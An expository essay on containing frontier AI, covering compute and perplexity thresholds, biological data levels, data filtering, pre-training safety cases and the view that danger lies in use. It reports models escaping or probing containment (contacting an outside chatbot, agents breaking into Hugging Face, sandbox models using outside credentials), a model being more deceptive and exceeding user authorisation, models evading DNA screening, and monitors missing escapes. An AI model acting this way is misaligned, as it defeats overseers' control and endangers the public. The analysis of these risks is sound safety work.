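A few weeks can still be valuable if people use them to prepare. While testing Astra, OpenAI found two previously unknown faults in a program and began reporting them to its maintainers. Once the maintainers fix a fault and users install the update, a model that can exploit it is much less dangerous, whoever has the weights. Defences against a new pathogen take longer. Scientists developed the COVID-19 vaccines exceptionally fast, but the first people outside clinical trials received them about 11 months after researchers published the virus's genome.

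## Could containment be set before training, from what goes into a model?

Safeguards do little once a dangerous model has spread, so several proposals would put them in place before anyone can test the model. Before training, a developer knows how much computation and what data it will use, and it could base safeguards on either. It could also start every frontier model under strict containment and relax the rules only when evidence supports doing so, without having to predict what the model will be able to do.

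### Compute thresholds in law

A developer can work out a model's training compute in advance. If the model has *N* weights and trains on *D* tokens, the number of arithmetic operations is roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. The largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, from 2024, has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

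6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That total is above the threshold in EU law and below the one in Californian law.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold it considers just as risky.

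California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. These developers must publish a report before they release a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

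Neither law prescribes a level of containment. Their thresholds are more like a rule for which projects must go to a biosafety committee than like a biosafety level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, uses both laws' definitions to decide which models it covers. But the risk assessments it describes apply to models OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to models it uses internally.

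In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, proposed a scheme closer to containment. It used the first three of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and its own version of the fourth, and gave the upper two levels a compute trigger as well as the capability trigger.

| Level | Compute trigger | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
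| ASL-1 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | None | Register with a national authority | Pass safety audits by national authorities |
| ASL-3 | 10^26 operations | Get a national authority to approve a safety plan | Get national authorities to approve a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| ASL-4 | 10^27 operations | Get an international agency to approve a safety plan | Prove mathematically that the model meets its specifications |

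Pairing the triggers makes sense because authorities can apply a compute trigger before there is a model to test, while a capability trigger can catch a small model that turns out to be dangerous, though only once it exists. The release rule for ASL-4 is much less practical. Nobody knows how to prove mathematically that a large language model shares human values, which is one of the specifications on the institute's list.

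### What compute misses

Compute is a poor guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that needed 10^26 operations today would three years later need only

10^26 / 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10^24

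This is less than half of the EU's threshold, so an equally capable model would fall outside both laws' automatic rules. An early example was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, but by the formula above, DeepSeek had pre-trained the underlying model with only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

A rule based on compute alone could also give stricter safeguards to the weaker of two models from the same company. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier. OpenAI had found that training a model to reason at length took less compute than getting the same improvement from more pre-training. GPT-5 was the more capable model, and OpenAI applied its High safeguards for biology to the reasoning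 version of GPT-5 but not to GPT-4.5.

A fixed threshold produces more false alarms over time, because chips get cheaper and more companies can afford large training runs. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. Many of these were ordinary assistants that nobody would single out as dangerous a year later. Regulators could raise the threshold to exclude them, but would then miss more of the efficient models.

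Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, not to determine which safeguards a model needs. These errors matter less in a filter, as long as regulators can add models that it misses. Filtering by compute is also easy, since developers already budget for chips, and a small company with a small model can tell at once that the rules do not apply to it. But under this approach compute does not set containment, because the model still has to be examined to find out what it can do.

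### A limit on prediction error

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure. Mint's *Explained* reports that he wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Perplexity is another way of expressing the pre-training loss, *L*:

perplexity = *e*^*L*

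A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Because developers can forecast the loss, they could tell in advance whether a planned model would cross a perplexity limit. The limit would also still work if training became more efficient, because a model that reached the same loss with a tenth of the compute would still cross it.

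However, perplexity does not capture the capabilities a model gains after pre-training. OpenAI's published scores, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from post-training, so a limit on perplexity would have treated the two models alike. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without reducing its perplexity.

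He also notes that nobody knows the lowest loss a perfect model could reach, the *E* in the scaling law. This makes it hard to choose a limit, because the same drop in loss could be a large advance or a modest one. If a model's loss falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the drop removes half of its avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3.

Comparing companies is harder still, because they test on different texts and split them into tokens differently. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's head of AI has made this objection. Developers could solve this problem by agreeing on a common test text and scoring method, but they would have to keep the text out of everyone's training data. More fundamentally, the scores are not linked to particular hazards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear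 at which score.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and would make permission to pass the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor the models. The company argues that shared limits are necessary because careful developers otherwise fall behind less careful ones. It has not yet proposed a number for the first limit or a date for adopting it.

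### Biosecurity Data Levels

Training data is more directly connected to particular hazards than compute is. A model is unlikely to learn which mutations help a virus evade immunity if its training data contains nothing about viruses. In February 2026, Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu and colleagues proposed in *Science* that governments restrict access to a small part of new biological data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out the technical details.

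They divide data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn | Example of the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing on the lists below | The vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants, fungi and other organisms with complex cells | Genome sequences and protein structures |
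| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or evade detection | Measurements of how well viral proteins bind to different species' tissues |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that could infect people transmissible, harmful or resistant to immunity and drugs | Transmission rates of virus variants in laboratory animals |
| BDL-4 | How to make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Sequences of variants that researchers have shown to be more transmissible or harmful |

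The names deliberately echo biosafety levels, but Bloomfield and colleagues say there is no other relationship between the two systems. Data at BDL-3 need not come from an experiment at BSL-3. But both systems are meant to let qualified people do hazardous work under supervision.

BDL-0 data would stay open to everyone, and restrictions would tighten from BDL-1 upwards. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how data providers could require a physical security key to log in, limit how much each user downloads, keep tamper-proof records of access, and plant false records to help identify thieves. Providers could also hide identifying marks in the data so that officials could trace a leak, though these marks do not yet reliably survive editing.

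For the highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would run their programs where the data is held instead of downloading it, and staff would check the results before release. Anyone who trained a model there on highly hazardous data could not take its weights away. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way, but training a large model would need much more computing power than most such systems have.

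Some early evidence supports the idea. ESM3, a model that designs proteins, was trained without viral proteins and did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, and it was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people. In both cases, the developers weakened the ability they were targeting without having to test for it first.

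However, some of the Bloomfield team showed that this protection can be reversed. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect people, and it became better at predicting other such sequences, as well as variants of SARS-CoV-2 that escape immunity. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) similarly points out that anyone can retrain a filtered model on data that remain on the web. Restricting new data stops attackers from retraining models on it, but they can still use the sequences that scientists have already published.

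The levels also depend on knowing which data produce which abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of what viruses do are more dangerous than sequences alone, because it is hard to predict a virus's behaviour from its genome. If a model learned to make those predictions from sequences, the levels would miss a serious hazard at BDL-1. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness this way, and they call their levels hypotheses to test. Pannu told Axios that developers currently have no expert-backed guidance, so some make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data.

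False alarms would mostly affect scientists. A model trained on little data about human viruses is less useful to someone designing a vaccine, and a researcher who has to apply for access may choose another subject. These drawbacks would be greatest at the start of an outbreak, when laboratories need data quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. Someone would have to decide within days that an outbreak qualified, whereas researchers could use the SARS-CoV-2 genome in January 2020 without waiting for such a decision.

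### Filtering the text of a language model

General language models are harder to filter than Evo 2, because dangerous passages are scattered through billions of ordinary documents. A classifier has to find them, and even a good one makes a great many mistakes. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is dangerous, and that the classifier catches 99% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a billion documents, it would

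- remove 99,000 dangerous documents
- miss 1,000 dangerous documents
- remove about 10 million harmless ones

The harmless text removed is only 1% of the total, which a developer can easily do without. But it would probably be concentrated in microbiology and medicine, where the classifier is most likely to make mistakes. The 1,000 missed documents may not matter if each contains only a little hazardous information, but one complete set of instructions among them may matter a great deal.

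Two studies from August 2025 suggest that filtering training data can work. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text without material relevant to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about those threats and did no worse on unrelated subjects. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

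O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject rather than just remove its refusals. But 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the models' training data, so the result does not show what someone with more text and more computing power could do.

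Anthropic's study was less encouraging about the size of the effect. Its researchers filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model's score on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

Both teams used models far smaller than the frontier models of the time. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary chemistry and biology, which no developer would want to remove from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the conversation. A model connected to a search engine could therefore look up much of what it had not learned. A developer can block such searches on its own service, but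 not for people who run the model themselves.

Filtering is even less useful against cyberattacks, because skills such as Claude Mythos Preview's exploit writing seem to come from ordinary programming ability. A developer could delete articles about hacking, but the model would still learn how programs work and how they fail. To remove the skill reliably, the developer might have to remove programming, which is one of the main things its customers pay for. Defenders also need a model that can find faults, so even a perfect filter would make their work harder.

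Data filtering is therefore most promising for hazards that depend on specialised facts that few other tasks require. Biological weapons fit this description fairly well, though they also depend on laboratory skill. A developer still needs other safeguards for dangerous abilities that arise from the general skills it wants the model to learn.

### Safety cases before training

A developer who strictly contains every new model by default doesn't need to connect particular inputs with particular dangers. The developer assumes the model may be dangerous, isolates it, and gives it more freedom only after someone has made a convincing argument for doing so. Biologists took a similar approach to recombinant DNA after Asilomar, starting with stricter protection than they expected to need.

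Such an argument is called a safety case. Engineers write safety cases in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and Google DeepMind already required them before some releases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits its definition to deployment in a given context, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training.

OpenAI adopted this wider version after its second containment failure in three months. In September 2026, a model in training used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot through the internet's address-lookup system. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and on 28 September, during the pause, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning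 run. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

The argument would cover three layers of protection. Developers would first try to avoid teaching the model bad habits. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they would check the training tasks for loopholes, penalise models that exploit the tests, and track whether a model recognises that it is being tested. They would also isolate the model and use snapshots from the current training run to attack their own barriers. Finally, they would monitor the model live, and the run would pause automatically if nobody answered a priority alert in time.

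OpenAI also proposed rules about who decides. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, someone from another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. If staff later discover something that undermines the case, such as a new security flaw, they must be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

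A simple calculation shows why OpenAI wants several layers. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that training produces a model that tries to escape, a 10% chance that its barriers fail, and a 10% chance that the monitors miss it. If these failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

But the barriers and monitors may well not fail independently. A model clever enough to find a hole in the barriers may also be good at hiding its reasoning from the monitors. If the monitors miss half of the escapes that get past the barriers, the chance rises to 0.5%. In the Hugging Face breach, the monitors were not running, so the agents had to defeat only one of these layers. A good safety case would have to show that the layers are running and that no single weakness can defeat them all.

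OpenAI has put much of this into practice. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that the company resumed training on 1 October with its frontier models cut off from the internet. Staff now need an approved safety justification for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Before a model produces any output, its software must get authorization from a central service. The service can halt a job within 35 seconds, and if it breaks down, all requests stop until it recovers. This resembles a BSL-3 laboratory whose doors stay locked when the power fails, except that OpenAI's system also stops the work.

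OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's behaviour, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to more systems, the company relies more on evidence that the model behaves well.

### Is strict containment worth the cost?

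Strict containment produces false alarms by design, because the developer applies it to models that would have been harmless. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the chance *p* of serious harm without the extra containment, the fraction *f* of that harm it would prevent, the size of the harm *H*, and its cost *c*. It pays for itself when

*p* × *f* × *H* > *c*

If containment costs $50 million and would prevent half the damage from a $10 billion disaster, it is worth buying whenever the chance of that disaster is above 1%. A developer that can't put the chance below 1% therefore has reason to buy containment even if it doesn't know that the model is dangerous. A company might reach a different answer from society, since it pays for all of the containment but perhaps not for all of the damage.

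OpenAI told outsiders in August that its stricter security had taken substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Many jobs had to wait until staff could move them into safer environments, though OpenAI moved safety research first. By November, it was saying openly that the new requirements slowed its releases.

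Anthropic has accepted similar costs. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Many of these problems presumably existed while the company was training earlier models, which supports starting with strict containment.

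### Arguing about a model that does not exist yet

A safety case written before training seems to require knowing what the model will be able to do, and developers lack that knowledge. OpenAI concedes part of this when it says that new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

The best answer is to make the safety case about the containment instead of the model. A laboratory can show that its exhaust filters work without knowing exactly what a new virus does. Similarly, a developer can cut a training cluster off from the internet and show that its strongest existing models cannot find a way out. OpenAI says it continuously runs such tests, in which teams of models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

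This answer works only if the new model is not much better at escaping than the models that tested the barriers. Testing with snapshots from the same run helps, because each snapshot is nearly as capable as the model that will continue training. But the first snapshot with a new ability will have spent some time behind barriers that nobody had tested against that ability. A physical disconnection is more reassuring than a software rule because it leaves the model fewer faults to find.

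A complete list of known problems can also create false confidence. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi praises OpenAI's guidelines as far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries about arguments that list the risks and address each one, because the list may omit the dangerous one. He would also treat an escape attempt as an incident even if the barriers stopped it, which would give developers an earlier warning, much as near-miss reports do in laboratories.

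Containment also has to loosen eventually if the model is to be used. OpenAI's training guidelines apply to reinforcement learning. They do not cover internal or public use, or pre-training, when a model acquires most of its factual knowledge. OpenAI's later reviews cover the move to wider use, but they depend on tests that a model might recognise. Those tests can still stop a release. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the finished model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised.

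Under OpenAI's guidelines, only senior OpenAI staff can veto a training run. Internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, but NIH's draft rules would put outsiders on the biosafety committee itself. Thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would carry out tests, and regulators could block the training if they judged the risk unacceptable.

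## Does the danger lie in the model or in how it is used?

Every scheme described so far bases safeguards on the model itself or on what goes into it. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) object that whether an output does harm usually depends on who uses it and for what, and that the model seldom has this information. If they are right, a developer could predict a model's abilities perfectly and still not know how much harm its release would cause.

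### Context that the model lacks

Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a malicious file or web page. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click a link. The harmful part is whatever the link leads to, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. A developer can therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any persuasive emails, including those that honest businesses want.

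Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, such as how to keep cells alive, so a model guaranteed never to help an attacker would have to refuse to help bioengineers in general. Disinformation can consist of true statements. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had 50 times the effect of false ones. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later.

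Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse imagery. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that example when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether someone consented. Many developers block all nude images instead, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile tradeoff.

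This correction weakens their argument a little, because it means a developer can block a whole class of requests without knowing anyone's purpose, as long as few honest customers need it. Email clearly doesn't meet that condition, but writing exploits for other people's software might, because far fewer customers need it.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes an attack that consists entirely of innocent-looking steps. Someone gathers public information about a company's staff, picks a target, writes a friendly message and logs in with a password. The plan that connects the steps is in the attacker's own software, which sends the model one request at a time. Letting the model see more, such as a user's search history, could help it judge intent, but it would break the basic security rule that a program should have access only to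 what it needs, and it would create new ways to steal private data.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attackers try to use a model's output. Email filters and browser warnings already stop a lot of phishing, whether a person or a model wrote the message. Software companies can find and fix faults before criminals exploit them. For biological weapons, governments can control access to dangerous materials and have manufacturers screen orders for synthetic DNA.

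They would keep dangerous-capability evaluations but use them as an early warning for defenders. They also want outsiders to run the tests. A developer that tests its own model by building the best attack tool it can may discover a danger it cannot remove from the model, which gives it a reason not to test thoroughly.

Hosted models do have one advantage in their view, which is that the company can examine an account's whole history after the fact. Suppose that each of an attacker's requests is only 5% more likely to come from an attacker than from an honest customer. One request tells the company almost nothing, but 200 independent requests multiply the odds that the account belongs to an attacker by

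1.05^200 ≈ 17,000

Real requests from one account are related, so the true figure would be much lower, but the evidence still accumulates. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that developers had published too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring worked.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor aim more broadly for resilience, the ability of a society to absorb a shock and keep working. They agree with the governance scholars Marchant and Stevens that methods that assess a technology's risks in advance suit AI badly, because AI's risks are so hard to establish before people use it. Anthropic had the same difficulty when it tried to measure its safety buffer. The participants at Asilomar responded to unknown hazards with strict containment, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would prepare hospitals, software companies and governments for whatever escapes containment, including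 the stolen weights of a leading model.

They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful models in a few hands. Nonproliferation depends on a single barrier, so one leak can defeat it. It also leaves many products relying on the same few models, so one flaw affects them all.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to calculations that favour strict containment when the expected damage exceeds the cost of containment. These calculations need a probability of disaster, and they argue that there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise enough model of AI to estimate one. This is a fair criticism of any exact figure, but a developer still has to decide whether to isolate its training cluster. If it decides against isolation to save money, it is acting as though the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose measures that help whatever the risk turns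 out to be. That approach works better for governments funding DNA screening than for a company about to start a training run.

The journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's dangers are unusual because they emerge without even the developers expecting them, and that this could justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If restrictions delay access by a few months at most, they think the urgent task is to strengthen defences during that time. They also say that rules restricting companies before anyone has shown harm need an especially strong justification, since the companies are not the people who would use the models to commit crimes.

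Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are likely to face real danger, and they describe the US government's record on resilience as underwhelming. They say limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run, though it is no "silver bullet". These concessions matter for timing, because a hospital with outdated software remains exposed until defences are in place.

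### What biosafety has in common with this view

Biosafety supports part of the objection, because a laboratory may test a patient's blood for HIV at one level but need a stricter one to grow the virus. Committees also consider vaccines and treatments, which are downstream defences in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers in other fields also traditionally assess a system in its context of use, for example a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. They call this downstream safety and contrast it with "upstream" work on frontier models, which mostly concerns dangers not tied to one application.

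A biosafety committee can rate the organism and the work together because it sees a written plan, knows who will carry it out and can inspect the lab. The developer of a popular chatbot gets no such plan from its users. It can ask some of them who they are and what they need, but only if it gives those users a separate form of access.

Research on the most dangerous organisms requires strict containment even when its purpose is good. Scientists grow Ebola virus at BSL-4 whether they are developing a vaccine or studying how the virus enters cells. Countries agreed to keep smallpox virus at only two laboratories, however valuable research elsewhere might be. A single escape of either virus could start an outbreak, regardless of why someone had been growing it.

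Model weights resemble these viruses in that a single escaped copy may be enough to spread the hazard. But weights, unlike the viruses, do nothing until somebody runs them, so how far the comparison holds depends on how much harm one person, or one unattended model, could do.

### Harms that need only one attempt

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, because companies have to build products and reorganise work around them. But in their reply to Thompson, they say that an attacker can skip this slow adoption process. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

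Whether the danger lies in the model or in how it is used probably depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do. If filters stop 99.9% of a million phishing emails, 1,000 still get through, which a country can tolerate. It may not be able to tolerate even one successful attack with a weapon that could start a pandemic. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, assuming the attempts are independent.

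| Number of attempts | Defences stop 95% of attempts | Defences stop 99.5% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |

Making the defences ten times as reliable helps about as much as preventing nine-tenths of the attempts, and doing both helps far more than either alone. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about downstream defences and still want to restrict the model. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a reply to them, takes a similar view. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or its use, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

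A capable model might also help an attacker get past the defences, which the table treats as fixed. DNA screening is one of the defences Narayanan and Kapoor rely on most. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026, could design DNA fragments that would pass a manufacturer's screening and still assemble into a dangerous virus. The model met all five of the test's criteria for one of ten viruses. It did best at avoiding detection and at designing fragments a manufacturer could make, and less well at designing fragments that would fit together as intended. Anthropic concluded that its models can evade some kinds of screening but cannot reliably produce a working design.

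Another of Anthropic's exercises suggests that a lack of expertise may become less of a barrier, at least for planning. Teams of biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant disease specialists, and seven of nine participants said they could not have finished without the model. The exercise had only five teams and nobody had to grow anything, so it provides little evidence about the laboratory steps that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the hard part.

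A model's own abilities matter more if its weights are stolen. A thief who runs the weights on private computers avoids the developer's filters and account records, and the developer can't suspend the thief's access. The advantage that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to hosted models is then lost, and only the downstream defences remain. Vetting customers carefully doesn't reduce this risk, because the thief is not a customer.

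Some harms involve no malicious user. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious containment failures around the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor say their 2024 argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to other failures. But they also expect downstream security to protect people from misbehaving models, and Hugging Face did announce the intrusion before OpenAI's own alarms went off.

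There is good evidence, though, that this kind of danger lies partly in the model. Anthropic put several models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, where most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The setting was the same, so the difference came from the models. The figure for Mythos 5.2 may understate its tendency to do this, because it suspected more often than earlier models did that it was being tested.

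### One model with two names

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two versions, with different safeguards for different users. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 is for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The table summarises what each version is meant to allow, as described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

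| Request | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic biology and medical questions | Allowed | Allowed |
| Biology research and development | Goes to an older model, Claude Opus 5 | Allowed for approved life scientists |
| Finding faults in source code | Allowed | Allowed |
| Finding faults in compiled programs, writing exploits, simulating attacks on a network | Goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 | Allowed for approved security teams |

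Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A simple detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything related to cyberattacks. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations and helps determine which to block.

The filter still can't detect a user's intent, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's problem of missing context. Anthropic's solution is to guess the context from the kind of file. People write a program as source code and distribute it as a compiled, machine-readable version. Anthropic blocks searches for faults in compiled programs because attackers do this more often than defenders, though it accepts that some people have innocent reasons.

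Vetting replaces some of that guesswork with information about the user. Like a biosafety committee's approval, it is limited to a field, so an approved biologist gets looser filters for biology while the other filters stay in place. Another route is Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos 5.2 and is open to all of Anthropic's large business customers. It scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for people to review. Here Anthropic restricts what the model is used for more than who uses it, much as a laboratory may process a sample at a biosafety level too low for growing the organism.

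With its filters off, Fable 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on an old version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic reports that the filters triggered consistently in its cybersecurity tests, and concludes that Fable 5.1 is no more useful for such work than Opus 4.8. But the four tests it reports all involve writing exploits, and Fable 5.1 will help anyone look for faults in source code. A criminal could use Fable 5.1 to find a fault and a different model to write the exploit, which is the kind of divided attack that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

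The filters also inconvenience honest users. When Anthropic launched the previous version, Fable 5, in June, its safeguards interrupted less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Anthropic says that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 with equally strong protection. If that is accurate, many of the earlier blocks added no protection. Still, the arrangement let the public use most of a model's abilities about two months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

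The two names refer only to deployment safeguards. Both versions need the same protection against theft because they share the same weights. Anthropic treats the model as having reached its lower weapons threshold, which calls for safeguards that include security for the weights. Customers can also copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic warns that people do this on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts, and that they can release the resulting model without adequate safeguards. A tier based on access therefore still depends on judging what the underlying model can do, in order to decide which requests need vetting and how well to guard the weights.

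### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would be how much harm occurs where downstream defences are already good. For cyberattacks, researchers could compare organisations that install updates quickly with similar ones that don't, as open-weight models gain abilities that only closed models had before. If losses rose only at the poorly defended organisations, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If losses also rose at the well-defended ones, restricting models to give those organisations extra time would be worthwhile.

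The results from Firefox so far support both sides. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the browser, says each round of work with Claude has left fewer and subtler faults. He also says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures. The browser is presumably getting safer, but an attacker with next year's model might still find plenty of faults. Most organisations have nothing like Mozilla's staff or early access to new models.

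For pandemics, waiting for a record of harm would be reckless and would reveal little about the risk. If the chance of an AI-assisted attack were 5% a year, the chance of five years without one would be 77% (0.95^5), compared with 98% if the yearly chance were 0.5%. Five years without an attack would therefore barely help distinguish a serious risk from one a tenth as large.

Researchers would have to test the defences directly. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI, to find gaps in the controls. If these teams almost always failed at the same point, such as buying the materials, no matter how capable their model was, there would be a strong case for concentrating on that point. If they got further with each new model, the model's abilities would deserve more weight. Anthropic's DNA screening test measures a small part of this, but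 the company plans to retire the test because it doubts the scores show whether a design would work in a real laboratory.
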